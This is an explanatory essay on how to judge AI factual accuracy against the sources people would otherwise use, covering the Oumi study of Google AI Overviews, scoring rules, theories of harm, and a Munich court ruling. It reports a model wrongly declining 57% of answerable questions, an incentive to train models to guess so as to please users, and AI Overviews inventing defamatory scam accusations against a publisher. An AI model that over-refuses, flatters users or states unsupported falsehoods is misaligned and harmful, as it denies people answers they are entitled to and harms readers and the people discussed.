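# Judging AI accuracy against the sources people would otherwise use

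## What it means to judge a model against other sources

People now ask AI systems many of the factual questions they used to take to a search engine, a forum, a reference book or a doctor. To judge how much to trust a system, researchers usually give it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. Some researchers, companies and commentators think that count is incomplete on its own. They also want to know whether the system would leave a person better informed than the source that person would otherwise have used, since that source makes mistakes too. The choice of method matters because it can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. A system that is wrong one time in ten fails a standard that allows one error in a hundred, but it is more accurate than a source that is wrong one time in five.

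### The 91% figure

In a widely reported test, the startup Oumi measured the accuracy of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. At the request of the New York Times, Oumi ran the questions in SimpleQA, a public test set from OpenAI, through Google Search and recorded any overview that appeared. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, reports that across 4,326 searches the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

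The percentage excludes searches that produced no overview and overviews whose citations Oumi could not trace to a particular passage. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded each overview only on its answer to the question, so an overview could contain other false statements and still count as right. Oumi separately checked whether the cited pages supported every claim, and found that 39% of overviews were both right and fully supported.

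The Times calculated that, with Google handling more than five trillion searches a year, 91% accuracy would mean tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That calculation assumes that every search brings up an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as the test. The first assumption is false. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found overviews on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries, and at that rate the hourly total drops from about 50 million to about 7 million. That is still a lot, but nobody knows how many wrong answers the same people would have picked up from the ordinary links. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* criticized the study on this point, arguing that the real question was whether users end up with more correct information than they would have had without the overviews.

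Google had different complaints about the study. Ortiz, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, quotes the company's fullest reply, in which Google said the study used one AI to grade another and relied on an old, error-filled benchmark whose questions do not reflect what people search for.

The benchmark contains a small number of errors. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, estimates that around 3% of the questions are faulty, which could move the 91% by about three points in either direction. Google researchers later published a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes removing wrong answers and near-duplicates, including most of a batch of 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Oumi replied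 that Gemini models' scores on the old and new sets are within about three points of each other.

AI graders can mark short answers reliably. Wei and colleagues read 300 responses that their AI grader had marked and disagreed with it on two. Deciding whether a web page fully supports a paragraph is harder, and the 39% figure depends on that judgment. Oumi checked its judges by hand, but only on a small sample.

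Google's objection to the questions is stronger. OpenAI's trainers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong, and the resulting questions are about things like whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Maarten Sap, who works on language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid". Real queries have no answer key, though, so researchers who use them tend to measure something other than accuracy. Xu and colleagues split overviews on real trending queries into 98,020 claims and found that 11.0% lacked support in the cited pages. Oumi's figure on SimpleQA was about a third. The gap may be partly because Oumi checked claims against the cited passages, while Xu and colleagues checked them against whole pages. Neither figure is an error rate, because a claim can match its source and still be false.

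Even if Google were right about everything and the true score were 95%, that score wouldn't help readers judge whether people should use the feature.

### Scoring against a key

An answer key is a list of questions with the answers that graders will accept. For SimpleQA, one trainer wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time and linked a web page that supported it. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. They also required sources from at least two different websites. A grader then marks each of a model's responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

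Because a source can decline to answer, judging it takes two measures. The answer rate is the share of questions on which it gives a definite answer, and conditional accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. A source can do well on one and badly on the other. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* originally gave models only the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 *SimpleQA Verified* added an instruction to guess, and the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1% across the models that were re-run. "Percent correct" scores from before the change therefore measure different behavior from those after it.

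Accuracy figures can differ widely even for the same company's models and the same style of question. The Times reported Oumi's result alongside Google's own finding that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time. That figure comes from Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), which gives Gemini 3 Pro 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified. That test measures what a model can recall without searching, whereas AI Overviews search before answering.

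A study that compares an AI model with another source needs an answer key just as much as a study of the model alone, because it has to check both the model and the other source against the truth. Medical researchers face the same task when they compare two diagnostic tests. According to the review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, they prefer a design that gives every participant both tests and the reference standard, which is the best available way of establishing who has the disease. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* adds that a single reference standard should ideally verify all the tests.

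If a model is scored by how often it agrees with a trusted source, every question on which the model is right and the source is wrong counts as the model's mistake. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the medical version of this problem, in which a new test judged against an imperfect older one can never appear more accurate than the older one, even if it is. A milder form of the problem arises when the answer key draws on the source being compared with the model. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, so comparing an AI model with Wikipedia on that set would give Wikipedia a large advantage.

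A search engine returns a page of links rather than an answer, so its accuracy score depends partly on how someone is assumed to read that page. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated readers. They took 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs and labeled each search result as a yes, a no or neither. Their "lazy" user accepts the first definite answer on the page. Their "diligent" user goes with the majority of the first three definite answers, and reaches no decision if the top ten results contain fewer than three.

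### Two kinds of pass mark

Even after both sides are marked against the truth, someone has to decide what counts as good enough. A fixed standard is a pass mark set without regard to how other sources perform, such as a maximum rate of false answers. Wei and colleagues suggest a scoring rule of this kind, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a declined question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. The total is positive only if the model's conditional accuracy is above *p*/(*p* + 1), so a penalty of 9 sets a pass mark of 90%. If every overview Oumi assessed counts as an attempt, the February version passes with 0.91 − 9 × 0.09 = 0.10 points per question, and the October version fails with 0.85 − 9 × 0.15 = −0.50. Someone who thinks false answers deserve a heavier penalty could choose 19, which raises the pass mark to 95%, and both versions would fail. Wei and colleagues admit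 that the choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary.

A relative standard is a pass mark set by how well another source does on the same questions. Google applied a loose one in its reply to the Times study when it claimed that AI Overviews meet the same bar as its other search features. Setting a relative standard requires choosing a source to compare against, but not choosing a penalty.

The SimpleQA paper includes a possible human comparison. To check the answer key, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader passed 94.4% of the answers. Wei and colleagues then read the 56 failures. The grader had wrongly rejected 15, the questions themselves were at fault in 28, and the other 13 were the trainer's mistakes. Thirteen mistakes in 1,000 questions is a far lower error rate than that of a summary that is wrong 9% of the time. But hardly anyone looks up a museum's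 opening year the way this trainer worked, as a paid job, citing sources, and on a set from which the makers had already removed every question that two earlier trainers answered differently.

The comparison source is whatever a study compares the AI model with, such as a search engine, a forum, a doctor or a paid trainer. The realistic alternative is the source a person would have used for a particular question if the AI model had not been available. A study uses one comparison source for everybody, but the realistic alternative depends on the person and the question, and for some questions the person would have looked nothing up.

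### Added and avoided errors

Total errors for each source don't show which questions each one gets wrong, and this matters to the people asking. An added error is a question that the AI model gets wrong and the comparison source would have gotten right. An avoided error is a question that the model gets right and the comparison source would have gotten wrong. Errors that both sources share make no difference to which one a person uses.

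Suppose a researcher asks a search engine and an AI model the same 1,000 questions and marks both against an answer key. The search engine gets 200 wrong and the model gets 150 wrong. The number of errors the model adds depends on how many questions both get wrong.

| Invented example, 1,000 questions | 50 shared errors | 150 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 50 | 150 |
| Only the model wrong (added errors) | 100 | 0 |
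| Only search wrong (avoided errors) | 150 | 50 |
| Both right | 700 | 800 |
| Net gain from using the model | 50 | 50 |

The net gain is 50 in both columns because the shared errors cancel out when one total is subtracted from the other. In the right-hand column, switching from search to the model hurts nobody. In the left-hand column, the model gets 100 questions wrong that search would have got right, and the 150 it corrects don't help the people who asked those 100. If the researcher has no answer key and marks the model by its agreement with search, and the shared errors are identical wrong answers, the model scores 75% in the left-hand column and 95% in the right-hand one, although its true accuracy is 85% in both.

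Machine-learning engineers make the same comparison when they replace an old model with a new one. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and "positive flip" for the opposite. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the number of negative flips by the new model's total errors, which gives the share of errors that keeping the old model would have prevented. In the invented example, that share is two-thirds in the first case and zero in the second. Google's move from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 raises the same issue, since a rise from 85% to 91% could still include a fair number of negative flips.

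It is hard to guess how much a model's errors overlap with those of other sources. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. That finding only covers overlap between models. An AI Overview draws on web pages, so it probably shares many errors with ordinary search, but finding out requires measuring the overlap question by question.

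The Times article seems to have an example of both a shared error and an added one. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987, but the right year is 1986. Of its three linked sources, one had no date, one was inexact and the third, a Wikipedia page, contained both years. A person clicking through might well have concluded 1987 too, which would make this a shared error. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organization's own list of inductees, which included Ma, but reported no record of his induction. That looks like an added error. Both verdicts are provisional, because the cited pages are not always the ones a searcher would have seen. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query. The overviews also vary between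 searches. The Star notes that two identical searches seconds apart can produce one right answer and one wrong one, so a question may count as an added error on one run and not on the next.

If a search would have found nothing and the model gives a false answer, the person ends up misinformed rather than uninformed. The definition above does not count this as an added error, so a careful study would report such cases separately.

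### What a source gives and what a person believes

The methods described so far score text or, for search, text plus an imaginary reader. A study can instead score what real people believe after using a source. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) similarly distinguishes the quality of a system's output from its effects on people's attitudes and behavior.

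Scoring the text of an AI answer and testing what its reader believes afterward can give different results for the same search. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and read in the AI overview that there were no credible reports of a death. Directly below it was a Daily Mail headline about Hogan's death. The overview's text was wrong, but Punwasi noticed the contradiction, so a test of his beliefs a minute later might have found no error. A reader who stopped at the overview would have failed that test.

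To score beliefs, researchers have to give people the sources and mark their answers. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models* (Simmich, Ross and Russell, 2025) did this with 97 Australian adults, Microsoft's Copilot and Google search. This method costs more than running questions through a script, but it also picks up effects that an answer key can't, such as how people respond to a source that sounds certain. Sap described an example to Ortiz. He and his colleagues showed people trivia questions with only the opening words of a response and no answer. Nearly 90% trusted the response when the opening sounded certain, and about 90% chose to look up the answer when it sounded unsure. Two sources with the same score against an answer key can therefore leave readers with different numbers of false beliefs if one sounds more certain when it is wrong.

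## The case for comparing AI with what people would otherwise use

In his 2023 post *The Best Available Human Standard*, on his blog One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, proposed a rule of thumb for deciding when to use AI. The test is whether the best AI a person can get, at a particular time and place, would solve the problem better than the best human actually able to help. An experienced founder gives better business advice than GPT-4, the best widely available model that year, but most people with a business idea don't have one to call.

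Founders were one of his two worked examples. He cited a study in which about a third of Americans had had a startup idea in the previous five years, but fewer than half of them had done any web research on it. To show what an AI "cofounder" could offer them, he spent 20 minutes having GPT-4 suggest ideas, write a pitch, build a clickable prototype of a tool for teachers and then criticize it as a teacher would. His other example was coaching. He cited a meta-analysis in which regular debriefs improved team performance by up to 25%. Many teams rarely hold them, or do so only after something has gone wrong, so he offered instructions for having GPT-4 lead a debrief.

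Mollick admitted that he had only "hints and intuitions" that AI passes the test in either field. He listed faults of language models, including plausible falsehoods, bad math, bias, unpredictability, and their use for phishing and breaching privacy. He didn't think the AI of 2023 could do education, health care or mental health work well or safely. He still wanted experts to study those uses quickly, because people were already relying on AI for them and because "For many people, the Best Available Human is nobody." Eastwood's *How to tap AI's potential while avoiding its pitfalls in the workplace* reports a 2024 talk in which Mollick said people should check the output even when the AI passes the test, because everyone tends to "fall asleep at the wheel" once a model is good enough.

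People don't always turn to the best available human. Someone with a rash may be able to phone a nurse for free and still ask a forum instead. Mollick's test compares the AI with the nurse, but the realistic alternative is the forum, which is probably easier to beat.

### Search engines as the alternative

For factual questions, the usual alternative to AI is a search engine. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, argues that anyone worried about foreign propaganda in AI answers has to compare them with existing search tools, which were never perfectly useful or neutral. Unbiased information "was never really a state of affairs", he says in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which reports on an experiment NPR ran with the ratings company NewsGuard. Because search engines are biased too, an AI error isn't necessarily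 worse than what people would otherwise have found, though this doesn't show that AI is any less biased. Wack was still critical when Meta's chatbot repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers and included a caveat only in the sixth paragraph. He said a caveat was better than none, but questioned whether one that readers had to scroll so far to find would excuse the company.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, objects in *Comparing the wrong things* (2025) to concluding "don't use AI" from "AI got this wrong". He would compare what a person understands after searching with what a person of similar ability understands after asking a language model. Matching for ability matters because a skilled searcher can do better than a careless chatbot user even if the chatbot is the better tool. "How does that map out? I don't know!" he writes, and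 he discloses that he does occasional paid consulting for Google. For him, understanding also involves more than holding the right belief. In his example, which concerns a popular claim about what the Dogon people of West Africa knew, the serious failure is being unaware that researchers have studied the claim since the 1930s and that all their work counts against it, rather than believing the claim itself.

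Caulfield used to be more doubtful. In an earlier essay, *Google Search's AI is (or should be) about cognitive load*, he compared web search to a thrift shop, because people piece together an answer from pages written for other purposes. He had watched students search for more than a decade, and the results that addressed their question directly were almost always the worst ones or the ones selling something. But he also called Google's AI summary on shoes for plantar fasciitis, a painful foot condition, "a lousy answer". He couldn't tell whether it came from the Mayo Clinic or a shoe company, and it left out the advice to wear the shoes indoors too, which he kept seeing in the ordinary results.

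By 2026 Caulfield was telling NPR that he prefers to start with chatbots and Google's AI Mode when looking for new sources outside his field. His *Look before you leap* gives a likely reason. He writes that in about three years, finding relevant sources has gone from one of the harder problems in search to one of the less pressing, for people with the right skills. He still judges the sources himself, so his habit is weak evidence about people who read the AI's answer and stop.

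Sethi, in *ChatGPT is not a reliable source of information* (2025), came to a similar view reluctantly. He set out to show that web search beats chatbots, because chatbots give one confident answer without context and tend to tell users what they want to hear. He found several examples in his search history, but then his case began to weaken. When he looked for critical essays on Alain-Fournier's novel *The Lost Estate* on Kagi, a search engine that costs $10 a month, he had to get through paywalled summaries and offers of help with school papers to find a handful of good ones. Google was worse. ChatGPT's research tool led him to the same essays with far less work. He still checks everything a chatbot tells him and urges others to use web search, "even if it sucks".

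### The argument in steps

None of these writers lays the whole argument out. Pieced together, it goes like this:

1. People with a question will consult something. If they can't use an AI model, they will use another source.
2. A false answer harms a person only if the person would otherwise have done better.
3. So withholding a model that makes fewer errors than its rivals leaves people worse informed.

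The opening claim is true of many questions, but not all. Mollick's own figures include many would-be founders who looked nothing up, so their alternative to AI was no answer. This makes a correct AI answer especially valuable to them, but it also makes a false one harder to excuse, because no other source would have misled them. "The Best Available Human is nobody" supports both points, though people usually quote such lines only for the first.

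The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the errors a model prevents for some people make up for the errors it adds for others. That is often reasonable, but it is a judgment about trading one person's loss for another's gain, which accuracy figures can't settle. The conclusion is also limited to two options, offering the model or withholding it, when a developer can often do something in between, such as having the model decline the questions it tends to get wrong.

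Whether withholding a model harms anyone is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about whether failing to benefit people counts as harming them. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, describes a case where Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them at the Joker's urging. Hanna thinks this harms Robin slightly, provided Batman would otherwise have given him the clubs. By that reasoning, a company that withdraws a model people rely on may harm them, but a company that never seriously planned to release a model probably doesn't harm anyone by withholding it.

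### When a false answer does harm

The claim that an error harms people only if they would otherwise have done better comes from the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an event harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off had it not happened. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition of harm and applies it to AI. On this account, the AI Overview's wrong year for Bob Marley's museum did the reader no harm if it was a shared error, though an added error could still be harmful.

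In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a hypothetical hospital that uses a system to read brain scans because it is more accurate overall than humans. The system misses one patient's operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have caught it. The family says the system harmed the patient. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the death should be compared only with what could have happened under that policy. The simple comparative account of harm favors the family, since the system made an error that a human probably would have avoided. Beckers and colleagues treat the dispute as a disagreement about the default, meaning the level of well-being below which an outcome counts as harm. They don't think a formula can choose the default.

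The standard objection to the comparative account concerns harms that have more than one sufficient cause. In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) describe two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. The comparative account implies that neither shooting harmed him, because he would have died from the other shot anyway, and this is hard to believe. The same problem arises if an AI Overview and the web page below it give the same wrong dose for a child's medicine, and a parent reads both and would have trusted either one alone. The account implies that neither source harmed the child, so each publisher can cite the other's mistake in its defense.

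With AI, the person more often reads the model's answer and never reaches the page with the same error. Philosophers call this preemption. In Ben Bradley's example, which Hanna discusses, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack seems to have harmed him, even though he was about to die anyway.

In one defense of the comparative account, Derek Parfit and later Neil Feit suggested that the two gunmen harm the victim together, even if neither does so alone. Carlson and colleagues argue that Feit's version fails in the case of a man who takes two painkillers for a headache. One pill would have cured it, and the second adds only heartburn, but he would have taken each pill whether or not he took the other. Each pill therefore harms him, because without it he would have taken only the other and avoided the heartburn. Feit's rule counts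 a group of such harms as a harm, so the two pills together harm him. But they also benefit him, because with neither pill he would still have the headache, and an account of overall harm can't allow both.

Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, rejects the group reply for a different reason. He imagines two reviewers independently rejecting his paper at a journal where one rejection is enough to turn it down. If they hadn't both rejected it, one of them still would have, so even the pair made no difference. He keeps the comparative account and accepts that the reviewers did not harm him, but he thinks people can be responsible for bad acts that harm nobody.

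Hanna instead separates harm in one respect from harm overall. Life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits the patient overall. Batman's heart attack likewise harms him in one respect, because it kills him, but not overall. A false AI answer would also be harmful in one respect but not overall if the person would otherwise have found the same falsehood elsewhere. Hanna relies on something like Feit's group harm to get this result, so the painkiller case is a problem for his reply too.

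Beckers and colleagues change the test of causation. To decide whether one event caused another, they imagine the first event away but allow some facts to stay as they actually were. For a reader who stopped at the AI's answer, we can imagine that the model had not given the false answer while holding fixed that the reader never opened the other page. The reader then has no false belief, so the model's answer caused the one they actually have. This counts as harm if it leaves the reader below the default, so on this view an error the AI shares with the other page can be harmful.

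These disputes matter more for assigning blame than for choosing a tool. If a reader would have picked up the same falsehood either way, taking the model away doesn't help that reader, whichever theory of harm is right. The comparison is therefore a good reason to offer a model, but a developer who knows about an error and leaves it in place can't defend that by pointing out that the same error appears on a forum.

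The simple comparative account also gives odd results when one company controls both sources. Google supplies both AI Overviews and the ordinary results beneath them. If it let the ordinary results get worse, the overviews would count as less harmful on this account, although they would be no more accurate than before. Hanna discusses a similar case in which Bobby Knight, in a rage, chokes a philosopher whom he would have dismembered before he took anger management classes. On the comparative account, the choking benefits the philosopher. Hanna would instead compare it with Knight not trying to hurt him at all.

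LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarizes Adam Wingårdh's broader objection that in most ordinary cases of harm, there is no definite answer to whether the victim would otherwise have been better off. That seems right about searches nobody made, since it may be unsettled which link a person would have clicked and whether they would have believed it. Researchers can still estimate how often people who search end up with a wrong answer. That estimate is enough for deciding whether to offer a model, though not for determining whether the model harmed a particular person it misled.

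### What a refusal costs

If people go elsewhere when a model declines to answer, they may get a wrong answer there, and scoring the model against an answer key doesn't count that error. Under Wei and colleagues' scoring rule with a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, a model with probability *c* of being right earns *c* − 9(1 − *c*) points on average by answering and 0 by declining, so it should answer only when *c* is above 90%. Scoring a refusal as 0 makes sense if the person then gives up. If the person turns to a source that is right with probability *r* and wrong with probability *w*, the refusal is worth *r* − 9*w* on average, and the model should answer whenever *c* is above (9 + *r* − 9*w*)/10.

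| What people do after a refusal (invented figures) | End up right | End up wrong | No answer | Model should answer above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give up | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| All ask a forum | 70% | 20% | 10% | 79% |
| Half ask the forum, half give up | 35% | 10% | 55% | 84.5% |
| All ask a doctor | 98% | 2% | 0% | 98% |

When a person's alternative is poor, a model can justifiably answer with a lower chance of being right, but when the alternative is good, that chance must be above 90%. People who favor the comparison tend to use it to defend answering, but for someone with a good doctor, it is a reason for the model to decline more often. In practice, a model can't determine its exact chance of being right or where each person will go next, so its developer has to set a policy for everyone who might ask.

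Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted part of this reasoning. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice". They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. When Claude weighs possible harms, they want it to consider whether the information is freely available anyway. That passage is about dangerous information rather than false answers, and availability alone doesn't decide how Claude should respond. If someone asks for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home, they want Claude to hesitate even if the person could find the instructions elsewhere.

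Refusals can also keep people from getting correct answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers among the questions it attempted, but wrongly declined 57% of the answerable ones. In the paper's own experiment, 599 people in the United States each rated 18 responses from what looked like a live AI system. The system declined none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Refusals didn't increase trust in the system's other answers either, which people rated as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

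A company that trains its models to please users therefore has a reason to let the models guess, whether or not guessing leaves people better informed. The experiment can't show whether it does, because Nahar and colleagues didn't measure where people went for an answer after a refusal.

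## The case for a fixed standard of accuracy

People who oppose the comparison hold the speaker responsible for a false statement, even if the listener's other sources are less accurate. A newspaper that prints a false accusation can't defend itself by showing that the rumors in town were worse, and opponents see no reason to treat an AI company differently.

### Negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard of this kind when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. They first considered a rule against harmful falsehoods. Applying it would mean tracing a statement's effects long afterward, which is difficult and expensive, and it would miss people who never learn they were misled. On the comparative account of harm, an investigator would also have to work out what each person would have read instead. Evans and colleagues prefer to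 judge the statement itself.

They also considered requiring AI systems to be honest, meaning to say only what they believe. But it isn't clear what it means for an AI to believe something, and the rule has a loophole. If training rewards a useful falsehood, a system can pass the honesty check by coming to believe it. Requiring truth closes the loophole, because the evaluator checks the statement against the world regardless of what the system believed.

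No system can be right every time, so the rule Evans and colleagues settle on covers only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. They imagine two sorts of institution to enforce the rule. Adjudication bodies would judge particular statements that someone had challenged, and certification bodies would assess whether a whole system is reliably truthful. Either the industry or the law could set them up.

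This is a third kind of pass mark, alongside a maximum error rate and a relative standard. It depends on what AI systems could reasonably have known, which may be much more or much less than a forum or a doctor knows. The table applies all three to hypothetical errors.

| Invented error | Counts toward a maximum error rate | Added error | Negligent falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a superstition that the person's usual forum also repeats | Yes | No | Yes |
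| Repeats a wrong date that every published source gives | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Confuses two companies that the search results keep apart | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a shop's posted hours on a day it closed early, when a phone call would have revealed the change | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The two sides disagree most about the superstition. Evans and colleagues complained that GPT-3 repeated common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Someone who would otherwise have asked a superstitious friend is no worse off hearing this from an AI, so the claim is acceptable under a relative standard. It fails the negligence standard because a current model can easily identify it as false. The person asking about the shop's hours would have done better to phone, but the correct hours were not available to any AI, so the mistake counts as an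 error under a relative standard but not under the negligence standard.

Under the negligence standard, someone still has to set the highest acceptable probability that a statement is false. Wei and colleagues made much the same choice when they set a penalty for wrong answers, and they called it somewhat arbitrary. Someone also has to decide what a system "should" have known. If Gemini 3 correctly answers a question that Gemini 2 got wrong, that is some evidence that a later system repeating Gemini 2's answer is negligent, but one correct answer could be luck. The advantage of the negligence standard is that it can become stricter as systems improve.

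Evans and colleagues would hold AI to a higher standard than people. Penalties for human lying often depend on intent, and employees who lie may be personally liable, but intent and personal liability are hard to apply to a machine. They also expect high standards to have smaller drawbacks for AI. Evaluators could monitor AI systems more closely than people and automate much of the checking, and an AI's right to lie seems less worth protecting than a person's.

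Their main worry is that the adjudicators who decide what counts as false will make mistakes, because nobody knows everything that is true, and that political interests could capture them for propaganda or censorship. They would therefore aim the rules at egregious untruths, let AI systems propose unconventional theories, and avoid tying adjudicators closely to precedent. A relative standard has a milder form of this problem. A study comparing two sources also needs an answer key, and a bad one misleads the study's readers, but a bad adjudicator could change what every AI system tells people.

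### Errors that users can't see

Another argument for strictness is that users often can't tell when an answer is wrong. In July 2026, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, published *Google Search*, an assessment that gave the nonprofit's lowest rating to AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Common Sense Media holds "information infrastructure to a high standard" because people base decisions on it and its failures are catastrophic and invisible.

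Its researchers ran 2,624 test interactions on accounts set up as belonging to an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Either feature could give a different answer when a question was repeated, and the wrong answers sounded as confident as the right ones. At times both recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had shut down in 2023, and neither a child nor most adults could have known that before calling.

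The largest group of tests concerned mental health rather than facts. For each feature, the researchers identified 214 prompts that called for a hotline or a medical referral. AI Overviews supplied one in 58% of those cases and AI Mode in 77%, and Common Sense Media judged both rates too low. The test plans covered only the two AI features, so these rates can't show whether a child would have been safer with ordinary search results. Those results include a crisis support box, which Common Sense Media considers safer than an AI-written reply. Links can also be unsafe, though. When a tester hinted at suicidal thoughts, AI Mode returned only a list of links, and some led to forums where users discuss such thoughts.

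The assessment's most damaging comparison is between two of Google's own features. After searches about extreme weight loss, a tester asked about a red mark on their knuckles. The AI Overview suggested skin conditions, while AI Mode recognized a sign of an eating disorder and urged emergency care. Common Sense Media concluded that Google already has safer technology it could use. This is close to the negligence standard, since AI Mode's answer is evidence of what the AI Overview should have recognized, and Google can't argue that no AI could have done better. Google told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts, but the researchers had not checked those changes before publication.

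Users won't abandon a product over errors they never notice, so there is good reason for someone to test a system before people rely on it. But this doesn't justify any particular pass mark, because readers also miss errors in forums and ordinary web pages.

### The Munich ruling

In a May 2026 ruling on an AI Overview, a German court applied the principle that speakers answer for their statements. The case (26 O 869/26) began with a January 20 search for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview opened with "Yes" and described the shop as notorious for dubious business practices. It said the company lured customers into subscription traps, demanded more money after they had paid, ignored their letters and kept changing its name to avoid being identified. It also tied the shop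 to two other companies and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. A second search six days later produced similar accusations, plus a story about surprise invoices for "Premium Gold packages" after supposed phone calls.

The publishing house and a subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond, complained to Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, where they complained again. On February 10 a search still brought up much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. In the meantime, other overviews appeared with a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

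Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the accusations or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had relied on a rule in German case law that search engines have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The judges refused to extend this rule to the overviews because they considered the overviews Google's own statements. The overviews reworded the search results, put them under new headings, and opened by confirming the accusation in the query. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

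The judges put the most weight on the fact that none of the linked pages contained the central claims. No page connected the publishers with the two companies. The first listed source, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publishers. Google pointed to customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and poor service, but the judges found no reliable evidence in them of subscription traps or of a link to the other companies.

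The missing sources also mattered because the publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusations. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, it could have ignored any claim that took real work to disprove, and the publishers would have had nobody to hold responsible.

Google also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check it through the links. The judges answered that a speaker is generally liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German press law already applies this rule to headlines, because some people read only the front page. The overviews made sense on their own and contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to check them. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claims for it if users had to verify every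 link, and none of their reasoning depended on how many users actually check the overviews.

Part of the court's reasoning does compare AI Overviews with another source. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that search engines had no general duty to check content, because people couldn't make sensible use of the internet without them. The Munich judges found no such need for AI Overviews, since ordinary links already let people find what they want. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers this the sharpest part of the judgment. The judges counted a good alternative against Google, just as people who want AI judged against its alternatives count a poor one in its favor.

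The judges were stricter than Evans and colleagues in one way, because this kind of liability doesn't depend on fault (LG München I, 2026, German text). But they also noted that Google could have checked the overviews against the pages behind them without contacting anyone, and had failed to do so even after the complaints. So the false link between the companies was probably a negligent falsehood too. The judges left open whether Google has any duty to check an overview before someone complains.

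The case doesn't settle which standard is better, because the false connection fails both. It was also an error the overview added, since someone who read only the linked pages wouldn't have found it. An overview that faithfully repeated a website's false accusation would be a harder case. The judges' points about Google's wording and headings would still apply, but their most important point would not.

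The case does show that a false statement can hurt someone other than the reader. The publishers hadn't asked a question, so it didn't help them that a searcher might have found worse information on a forum. Even if AI Overviews left searchers better informed on the whole, some would still have learned to avoid an innocent shop. The argument for comparing sources is about what users come to believe, so it needs a separate rule for the people that false statements are about. The ruling has the opposite gap, because it protects a company's reputation but not a reader who gets the wrong dose for a child's medicine.

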